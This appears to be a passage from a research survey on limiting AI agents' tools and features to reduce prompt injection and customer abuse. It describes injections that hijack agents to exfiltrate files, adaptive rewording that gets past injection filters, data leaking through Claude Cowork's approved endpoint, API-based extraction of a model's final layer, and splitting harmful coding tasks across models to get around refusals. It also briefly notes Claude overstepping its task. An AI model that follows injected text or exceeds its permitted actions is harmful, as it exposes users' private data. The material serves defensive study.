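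Shavit got these figures by replaying records of GPT-4o's earlier runs. The calculation assumes a blocked agent doesn't find another route, so it can't show whether displacement occurs. Shavit also tried live attacks on a current agent, but none succeeded even without a defence, so this trial couldn't show whether the check helps.

### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. They built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, with 560 attack cases. For example, an agent buying something might find that it has to log in to the shop first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

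The table shows how AgentDojo's tool filter performed on these tasks. Completion rates are for runs without an attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, tool filter | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 4.2% | 53.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 0% | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 0% | 60.0% | 1.7% |
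| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The filter often removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start but became necessary later. Li and colleagues attribute the low attack success rates of most defences they tested partly to this kind of over-blocking. An agent that gets almost nothing done gives attackers few opportunities but is also of little use.

The experiments used a fixed attack, so their results don't show how the filter would perform against an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing the defence.

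### Adaptive attackers

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revised its injections over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier attempts had worked. It did not test AgentDojo's tool filter. The most similar defence it tested was Progent, in which a language model writes rules about which tool calls are allowed and updates them as the agent works, while separate software enforces them.

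These are some of their results for GPT-4o-mini on three of AgentDojo's four environments:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Deletes text that looks like an injection | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to delete injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
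| Progent | Limits tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | Checks where the details of each call came from | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones got through because the attacker could reword an injection until it no longer looked like an instruction. Rewording helped much less against Progent, which blocks forbidden tool calls regardless of how the injection is worded.

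If an agent needs to send money, its list of allowed tools has to include a payment tool, but CaMeL can still check whether the account number came from the user or from a document that a stranger could have written. CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, though the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Progent's result is encouraging but not conclusive. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one partly because Ma and colleagues required every injection to be new, whereas a real attacker could reuse whatever works. On three of the other four models, the adaptive attack did better than the fixed one against Progent, though it never succeeded in more than 4.6% of cases. The attacker also had a small budget and did not know which defence it faced. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier study in which well-resourced attackers who fully understood the defences beat most of them more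 than 90% of the time. That study did not test any defence that limits an agent's actions, so it is unclear how well Progent would work against such attackers.

Like the tool filter, Progent worked poorly on open-ended tasks. When Ma and colleagues ran it on the AgentDyn tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of them, down from 46.7% without a defence.

Some newer models are less vulnerable to these particular attacks. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, and the adaptive attack in 1.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on well-known attacks, including the fixed one in these tests. If so, a low rate may reflect only the model's familiarity with the attack.

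### Showing dangerous tools only when they are needed

AgentDojo's filter chooses the tools once, at the start. Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which Iyer and Babu proposed in June 2026, makes a new list of tools before every step and sets extra conditions for dangerous ones.

Each tool is labelled low risk if it only reads, medium risk if it makes reversible changes, and high risk if it sends, deletes, shares or pays. Every medium- or high-risk tool has an authorisation condition, a fact that the system must have on record before it shows the tool to the agent. For example, the system must have confirmed the recipient for an email and the payment for a bank transfer.

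Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent has to find the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The system withholds the sending tool until it has confirmed the recipient and the agent has reached the sending step. Until then, an injected instruction to email a stranger can't succeed, because the agent has no way to send anything. If the user had asked only for a summary, the agent would never get the sending tool.

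Iyer and Babu measure exposure with two counts. Let V be the set of tools the agent can see, S the facts on record, and A(t) the facts that tool t requires.

- Attack surface is the number of medium- and high-risk tools in V.
- Unauthorised exposure is the number of those tools for which A(t) is not a subset of S.

For example, an agent might see tools for searching mail, changing a calendar event, sending email and deleting email. The last three carry some risk, so the attack surface is 3. If the system has identified the event but has not confirmed a recipient or approved a deletion, the unauthorised exposure is 2.

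The method also looks for a safer way to reach the goal by scoring each possible sequence of tools and choosing the one with the lowest score. The score is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, where each low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, each medium-risk tool adds 1 and each high-risk tool adds 4. The developer sets λ based on how much extra work they will accept to avoid risk. With λ at 0.5, a one-step shortcut through a high-risk tool scores 3 and a four-step route through low-risk tools scores 4, so the method chooses the shortcut. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the method chooses the longer route.

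### What the gating experiments found

Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark, which has 100 tools and 182 tasks. They ran the attacks on 80 of these tasks, in which a dangerous tool looks useful before the agent has authorisation, and worded each injection in three ways. A simple program acted as the agent and followed an injected instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible. This is a worst case, since a real model might refuse.

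| Tools the agent can see | Attack surface per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Those the agent has enough information to use | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
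| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools, yet every attack still succeeded because the remaining tools included the ones the attacks needed. As with the hitting sets described earlier, the number of interfaces a developer removes can be misleading, because it matters which ones are removed.

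The design of Risk-Aware Causal Gating almost guarantees its zeros, because an agent can't use a tool that the system withholds. The agent still completed every task at the higher setting, which is more informative. At the lower setting, the method sometimes selected a dangerous shortcut and then blocked it for lack of authorisation, so the task failed.

Iyer and Babu then replaced the simple program with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-OSS 120B and Amazon's Nova Premier. When the system showed the tools needed for the next step without checking authorisation, attacks succeeded 25% of the time on every model. With the full method, no attacks succeeded, and all seven models completed every task that required authorisation.

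The models all had the same 25% rate because of how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the next step appeared to call for a dangerous tool, and every model used it. The test also required models to choose a tool if their interface supported that requirement, so some may have had little opportunity to refuse. The 25% therefore reflects how often the benchmark offered a dangerous tool and can't be used to estimate how often real agents would misuse one.

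The protection also depends on who can record an authorisation. In the example of Dana's email, the system confirms the recipient when the agent reads the message. It must use verified information about the sender and ignore any claim in the message itself. If an attacker's text could record the confirmation, the system would treat it as the user's approval and show the agent the sending tool. When Iyer and Babu let injections set the authorisation, attack success rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the authorisation check.

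Risks remain even when the authorisation is genuine. After the system shows the sending tool, the agent may still retain what it read in a malicious email, and the method doesn't check what the agent writes or to whom. The method also doesn't cover mistakes in the risk labels or harm from low-risk tools. A tool that fetches web pages might be labelled low risk because it only reads, but Shavit found that leaving such a tool unchecked made agents less secure. Tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination, which labels for individual tools don't capture.

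Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels as well as the defence, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the defence on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. Their tasks also have known steps and simulated results. The AgentDyn tasks would be a harder test, because the system would have to work out the next useful tool before it is clear what the agent will find.

### Agents with powerful tools

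The benchmarks described so far use simulated services. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The servers had 122 tools in total for managing cloud computers, databases, personal data and local files.

The researchers used a language model to write 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, each malicious one with a plausible reason. The ordinary requests needed an average of 5.67 tools. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which gave 500 attacks for each model in each of two modes. In one mode the agent decided what to do step by step, and in the other it wrote a plan first.

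Attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. The average was 90.55% for agents that decided step by step and 79.05% for those that planned first. Planning first lowered the rate for three of the four models, including a drop from 94.6% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-V3.

The plans in this experiment guided the agents, but no software blocked calls that departed from them. This may be why the plans helped much less than Shavit's enforced plans, although the two studies used different models and attacks.

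Zhang and colleagues did not test any defences or compare agents with more and fewer tools. Their results show that agents with powerful tools can be very easy to hijack, but not how much less often this would happen if developers removed some of those tools. The contrast with the near-zero rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 also shows how much attack success rates depend on the test, so they are most useful for comparing defences within one experiment.

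Giving an agent fewer tools helps only if each remaining tool is properly limited. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested three models in three settings, using tools intended for a single purpose. All three models remained vulnerable in two settings. In the third, the narrowest tool stopped the attack, but a tool with broader options did not. A developer who judges an agent by the number or names of its tools may therefore underestimate what it can do.

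### From test results to real abuse

All these experiments measure whether an injection can hijack an agent during a set task, not how much abuse happens when companies use such agents for months or how much harm that abuse causes.

A benchmark usually gives every combination of task and attack the same weight, whereas real attackers choose their targets. AgentDojo's filter stopped most attacks because most tasks didn't need the tools the attacker wanted. An attacker interested in money could concentrate on agents that pay bills, which have to keep the tool for sending money. The share of successful attacks could then be much higher than the 7.5% in the test, even if the filter worked the same way.

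An attack's chance of success depends on the situation, so a rate of 7.5% doesn't mean that each new attempt has a 7.5% chance. An attack will fail however often it is repeated if the software refuses to run the tool it needs, but it may work the first time if the user's task already requires that tool. Attackers who learn to tell these situations apart can move to the easier targets, which is displacement. However, none of these experiments lets them choose another company's agent or another kind of crime.

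Users can also respond to a restriction. Few people would keep using an agent that completes 8% of its tasks, and many would probably restore the missing tools. To measure the effect on real abuse, a researcher would have to track which tools people leave switched on, how many agents attackers hijack, and what the victims lose.

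## Switched-off features and permitted channels in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted products people use for work, to stop attackers from using prompt injection to steal private data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works mostly by switching off ChatGPT features. Anthropic limited where its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could send data, and later had to tighten the rules for one approved destination because data could leak through it.

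### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026 for the Enterprise, Edu, healthcare and teacher versions of ChatGPT. It intended the setting for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. In June it extended the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that companies set up themselves, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported.

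The table follows OpenAI's help page as it stood in early December 2026.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only |
| Images | None from the web, and ordinary replies may show none; image generation still works |
| Deep research, which gathers and analyses material from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Code written there can't connect to the network |
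| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
| File uploads, memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Apps, OpenAI's name for connectors | Depends on the account |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

Most of the disabled features contact an outside server. Showing an image from the web, for example, means fetching it from a server, just as opening a page does. File uploads remain available because they bring data in, although a file can also contain hostile instructions.

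Lockdown Mode leaves a significant gap for developers who let Codex use the internet, because that channel stays open. Codex's own controls can limit it to named websites and certain types of request. OpenAI labels the setting that gives Codex internet access "Elevated Risk", but the label warns users without restricting access.

### Stopping theft at the last stage

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to get hostile instructions to the model, make the model follow them, gain access to private data and send that data out. Lockdown Mode targets the last step. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach ChatGPT and make its answer wrong. For example, someone who asks it to compare suppliers could get a recommendation that one of the suppliers planted.

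The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, and he considers the last by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. In the terms used earlier, the set of all outbound channels is a hitting set, because every route to data theft needs one of them. Lockdown Mode removes many of these channels but not all, since some apps can stay on.

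OpenAI calls the restrictions "deterministic", meaning that ordinary software blocks the connection regardless of the model's output. Willison welcomed this because an attacker may be able to manipulate a defence that relies on an AI system's judgement. He also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode to be safe from a determined attacker, ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against one.

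### Which apps can stay on

Apps are the main permitted channel. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode lets ChatGPT use data it has already copied from apps, but not fetch live data or make changes through them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Features for personal finance and shopping don't work at all.

In larger organisations the administrator decides which apps stay on, and which actions within each app. OpenAI left this choice open because some essential work depends on apps. It advises administrators by sorting app actions into two levels of risk:

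| OpenAI's rating | Actions |
|---|---|
| High, not recommended | Reading or writing through any untrusted app |
| High, not recommended | Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium, use with caution | Reading through a trusted app |
| Medium, use with caution | Searching an index of company data that the administrator manages |

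The ratings depend heavily on who can see what the agent does. A comment on a public page can reveal private data as effectively as a web request, while the same comment in a document shared by three colleagues is visible only to them. Outsiders can't see the agent read private data through a trusted app, but the agent could then send that data out through another app. An administrator therefore has to consider the apps together. OpenAI rates none of these actions as low risk.

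The administrator has to know who can see the result of every permitted action, and that may change whenever an employee shares a folder or invites a guest. OpenAI recommends leaving a write action switched off if the administrator can't confirm that an attacker won't see its effect.

OpenAI says data may still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. A large application has many features that nobody thinks of as outbound channels. The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) that researchers at the security company Check Point found data could leave through another feature of the ChatGPT app despite Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

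### What users lose, and what nobody has measured

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can still discuss an uploaded contract or draft a letter, but it can't carry out a task on a website or spend half an hour researching a question. Turning on Lockdown Mode also turns off Developer Mode, and vice versa. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the trade-off is worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what they work on.

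People with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes it more convenient, but it protects them only as long as they are willing to go without the features it blocks. Organisations can be stricter. If an administrator has given an employee a Lockdown Mode role, other roles can't restore what it blocks.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives a figure for how much the mode reduces data theft. A useful test would run the same attacks with the mode on and off, using apps a typical company approves. Attacks that need a disabled feature should fail by design, but it is unclear how many attacks would succeed through the remaining apps.

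Even a good result in such a test would be weak evidence that total abuse had fallen. An attacker who hides instructions on a website usually can't tell which readers use Lockdown Mode, and if few of them do, the attacker has little reason to stop. The mode could protect its users well while hardly changing the number of attacks.

OpenAI has become less reassuring about prompt injection. In June its FAQ described it as "not currently a major risk", though one that could grow, according to The Decoder. By December OpenAI had dropped that phrase and was calling prompt injection a known security risk. The change in wording doesn't show that attacks had increased.

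### Data that left Claude Cowork through an approved service

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, as a research preview in January 2026. It plans and carries out tasks using files in a folder that the user selects. It runs all code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's system. Software checks the traffic leaving that machine against a list of permitted destinations, which includes Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it.

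In May 2026 Anthropic described how this arrangement had failed. Outsiders had reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software let the traffic pass because Anthropic was an approved destination and it did not check whose account would receive the data. The virtual machine itself had worked as intended.

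Anthropic doesn't name the people who reported the problem, but the problem it describes matches a weakness that the security company PromptArmor documented two days after the preview began. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product. PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's report without fixing the flaw. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) also dates the first discovery to October 2025, but places the flaw in Claude Code. Either way, Anthropic launched a new product with a permitted channel that researchers had already shown to be unsafe.

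Anthropic fixed the problem by having software in the virtual machine block any request to Anthropic's service that lacks the credentials issued to that Cowork session. Claude can still use the service for the user's work but can't send data to anyone else's account there.

Anthropic couldn't easily have made this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. The restriction had to apply at a point where Cowork's requests could still be identified, and only to Cowork, because other customers use file uploads legitimately.

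The flaw made Cowork a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, because its permission to contact Anthropic served a stranger's account. The remedies are also similar, because permission now depends on both the destination and a credential that belongs to one session.

### Why a short allowlist can permit a great deal

Anthropic now suggests thinking of the allowlist as a "capability grant", rather than as a filter on destinations as it had before, because approving a destination gives the agent every function it can reach there. For example, if a company approves a document-sharing site so that its agent can fetch templates, it also allows the agent to upload files, post comments and invite guests if the site has those functions.

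The length of an allowlist is therefore a poor measure of how much it permits, because allowing ten sites that only publish information may be safer than allowing one that also accepts uploads.

An entry can also come to permit more without anyone editing the list, because the service may add functions. Anthropic raises a related problem with remote tools, which run on someone else's server. A company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep the version it checked, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the company approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises customers to treat all others as untrusted.

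An approved connector can also deliver unsafe material. A connector to a code-hosting site may be free of malware and still fetch a project description containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting tool output as carefully as web pages, though this slows the agent and doesn't catch every attack. After an attack, the records may show only a successful, authorised request.

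Connectors also let an agent reach beyond the virtual machine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that a connector that can post messages as the user can leak private data. It recommends making connectors read-only by default and having the organisation manage a central allowlist. Such a list is much more useful if it specifies permitted actions as well as services, as the controls for ChatGPT's apps do.

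### Fewer channels or narrower ones

Lockdown Mode mainly reduces the number of channels, while Anthropic's fix narrowed one that had to stay open. Both products use both approaches to some extent. Stored browsing is a narrower form of live browsing, and Cowork's allowlist blocks every destination that Anthropic or the customer hasn't approved.

A company can close a channel without working out which uses are harmful. OpenAI, for example, can turn off agent mode without knowing how an attacker would exploit it. But honest users then lose every good use of the channel. In experiments, tool filters left agents unable to finish most open-ended tasks.

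Anthropic's fix probably had almost no effect on honest users, who have little reason to have Cowork put files in a stranger's account. But Anthropic had to know exactly which use to forbid, and it learned this from outsiders. The fix also covers only one service, and any other approved destination where people can hold accounts would need its own rule.

Narrowing works best when software can easily distinguish proper from improper use. For example, it can check whose account will receive a file. A sales assistant that writes to new customers is a harder case, because an email to a stranger may be entirely proper. The company then has to accept some risk, ask a person to check, or do without the feature.

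The added software can also be faulty. In Anthropic's experience, the standard programs for isolating an agent held up well, but the allowlist software it wrote itself failed. Anthropic concluded that developers should be wary of custom components. The fix is also custom software, so developers should be wary of it too.

Isolation also has drawbacks. The security software that companies often run on employees' computers to detect attacks can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity records afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

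Both approaches work regardless of who is at fault. In the phishing exercise described earlier, the harmful request came from the user, so a system looking for suspicious instructions from outsiders had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outbound traffic and on access to the credentials would have stopped the attack.

### Asking the user instead

An approval prompt seems to avoid the choice between these remedies, because it keeps the feature and lets a person stop bad requests. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing them, running a command or using the network.

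By August, users were approving 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% mentioned earlier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Neither percentage measures how many dangerous requests users miss, since most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic also tested this directly. Hyrax, a software company's site, reports that people in the study saw 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%. A classifier, a program that judges whether each command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

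This is much better evidence than the approval rate, because every command counted was dangerous. People let about 86% of them through. Testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the difference would have to be large for prompts to count as a strong defence. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

People do seem to use their judgement when a decision is larger and comes up less often. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Many of these rejections may have nothing to do with security, because a user can dislike a plan for being slow or missing the point, but they still show that users don't approve everything Claude proposes.

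Restricting the agent can therefore make approval more useful, because people have fewer requests to review. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent work freely within the project folder but blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, though Anthropic doesn't say whether people examined the remaining ones more carefully.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. Interrupting can stop an agent that strays from its task over several minutes, but is less likely to stop a single request that sends a file out, because the request may finish before anyone reacts.

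Approval also requires knowledge that many users don't have. A programmer can usually tell what a command will do, but someone using Cowork to sort invoices may not. Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary for this reason. OpenAI made a similar choice for Canvas, where Lockdown Mode removes the user's option to approve network access.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Hightower (2026). Enterprise customers still have to turn it on themselves. Anthropic said auto mode had matched or outperformed human review on every measure it tested.

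Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and remained cautious.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But repeated attempts at the same scenario probably tend to fail together, and with only 72 scenarios the limit could be as high as 4%. Persistence also helps attackers, who in an earlier benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they could adapt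 over 100 attempts. In May, when an earlier version of auto mode was missing about 17% of the actions in which Claude overstepped its task, Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

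## Restricting API features and model access when the customer is the abuser

Lockdown Mode and the fix to Claude Cowork protect honest users from outsiders who try to hijack their AI assistants. But some customers open an account to write malware or copy the model. Separating the user's instructions from a stranger's doesn't help in that case, because the harmful instructions come from the user. Least privilege doesn't help much either, because it gives an agent the access its task requires, even when the task is harmful.

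An abusive customer can split the work into requests that look harmless, take some of it to another company's model, or buy access from a reseller. They can also download an open model and run it on their own computers. Because these routes involve several companies, no single company can close them all.

### What it cost to copy part of a model

AI companies usually keep secret the weights of their leading models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Customers use the models through an API, which lets their own programs send text to a model and receive its output. In early 2024, OpenAI's and Google's APIs offered two extra features. One showed the probabilities of the model's top few choices for the next word, and the other let customers make chosen words more or less likely.

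Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a customer could use these features to work out a model's last layer, which converts its internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. The width of this layer is a clue to the size of the whole model. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models, and the table shows what the API use cost for four of those models.

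| OpenAI model | Finding the layer's width | Copying the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The copied layers were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack could not determine.

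Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. The researchers say the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but they give no measured cost for the new versions. They report that the attack was ten times cheaper for a customer who could use both features together. At that ratio, banning the combination would raise the two GPT-3.5 estimates to about $20,000 and $80,000. That might stop a curious student, but probably not a rival company that can afford to train its own large models.

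Every version of the attack in the paper needed the feature for adjusting words, so removing that feature would block them all. But Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings might reveal the same information. Honest developers also used the feature, for example to keep a model's output within set limits. The researchers suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden words, which would preserve some of those uses.

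It is unclear how much harm the changes prevented. The last layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from someone learning it. A rival who wants the model's abilities can instead train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The company can't stop providing answers, because they are what it sells. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was any more dangerous than distillation.

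*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, a theoretical paper from later in 2024, lists other parts of language models that researchers have extracted, including prompts and the procedure for choosing words. It examines whether someone could efficiently copy the whole of a simpler kind of model by querying it. The answer matters for the long-term security of APIs but would not show what the attack on OpenAI's models costs now.

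### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

A customer may be able to get around one model's refusals by using a second model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with three versions of Claude 3, which refused harmful requests, and weaker open models, which usually complied but often lacked the skill. Claude did the difficult but harmless work, leaving the easy, harmful part to the open model.

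In one experiment, the task was to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw, with 300 cases based on 100 programming questions. The table shows the success rates. For each open model alone, it gives the rate for the better of the two approaches the researchers tried.

| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
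| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Opus never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. A company that tested only its own model would have concluded that Opus was safe in this respect, even though Opus could raise another model's success rate from 3.3% to 42.7%.

Withholding Opus would have made little difference to someone using Llama 2 70B, because Haiku, a less capable version of Claude, helped almost as much. The small difference between the two could be due to chance. Mixtral gained less from either, partly because it could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone.

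These early results come from models that are now well out of date. GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the programs, and another model wrote the questions. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for such flaws to explain, which seems reasonable, though the rates for real attacks could be very different. The experiment also shows a limit of monitoring, because the company behind the capable model would see only ordinary programming questions.

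### Withholding a model from the public

In April 2026, Anthropic went further than removing a feature. It announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

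Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

The public got a restricted version about two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. This resembles Google's treatment of Web Request in Chrome, where organisations kept the full interface and everyone else got a narrower one.

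By October, Anthropic had three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". In late November its newest Mythos model, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted organisations.

OpenAI put more emphasis on checking customers and less on limiting models, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In April, the company announced plans to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Customers at the highest levels could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and identity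 checks should determine access as far as possible.

Identity checks make abuse harder to hide, but they can't reveal what a customer intends to do. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for OpenAI's access scheme for businesses and security specialists, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Open models and resold access

Attackers have found other sources of AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

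Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that even older open models, such as DeepSeek, could be powerful when attackers ran them inside well-designed software. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. In the 2024 experiment, open models often failed because they lacked the skill. Attackers who can now do the whole job with an open model don't need a second model, and no AI company has a record of their requests.

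When an attacker uses resold access, the request may still go to a leading company's model, whose safeguards can refuse it, but the account is in someone else's name. The NCSC's findings, as Johnson reports them, don't show how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models.

The findings show that cheap alternatives to restricted models are available, but they are weaker evidence that restrictions drove attackers to those alternatives, because some may have used open models from the start or chosen them for their price. The attacks also did not require anything like Mythos Preview's abilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses were new. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them.

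The timing doesn't show whether the restrictions held attackers back. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still described no matching rise. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. Reports may have arrived late, or AI-assisted attacks may have grown while attacks overall did not. Attackers might also have needed those months to build better software around open models, even without Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions.

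Some security companies are turning clients away because they can't keep up with attacks, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026). They blame AI, though not every company agrees that the problem is this large.

### What the restrictions buy and who pays for them

Withholding a powerful model should matter most against attackers who need something that open models can't do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a major browser. In the cost model described earlier, their next option is difficult. Withholding the model does little to stop someone who breaks into neglected systems through well-known weaknesses, because an open model may be no harder for them to use. It also becomes less effective against the first group as open models improve.

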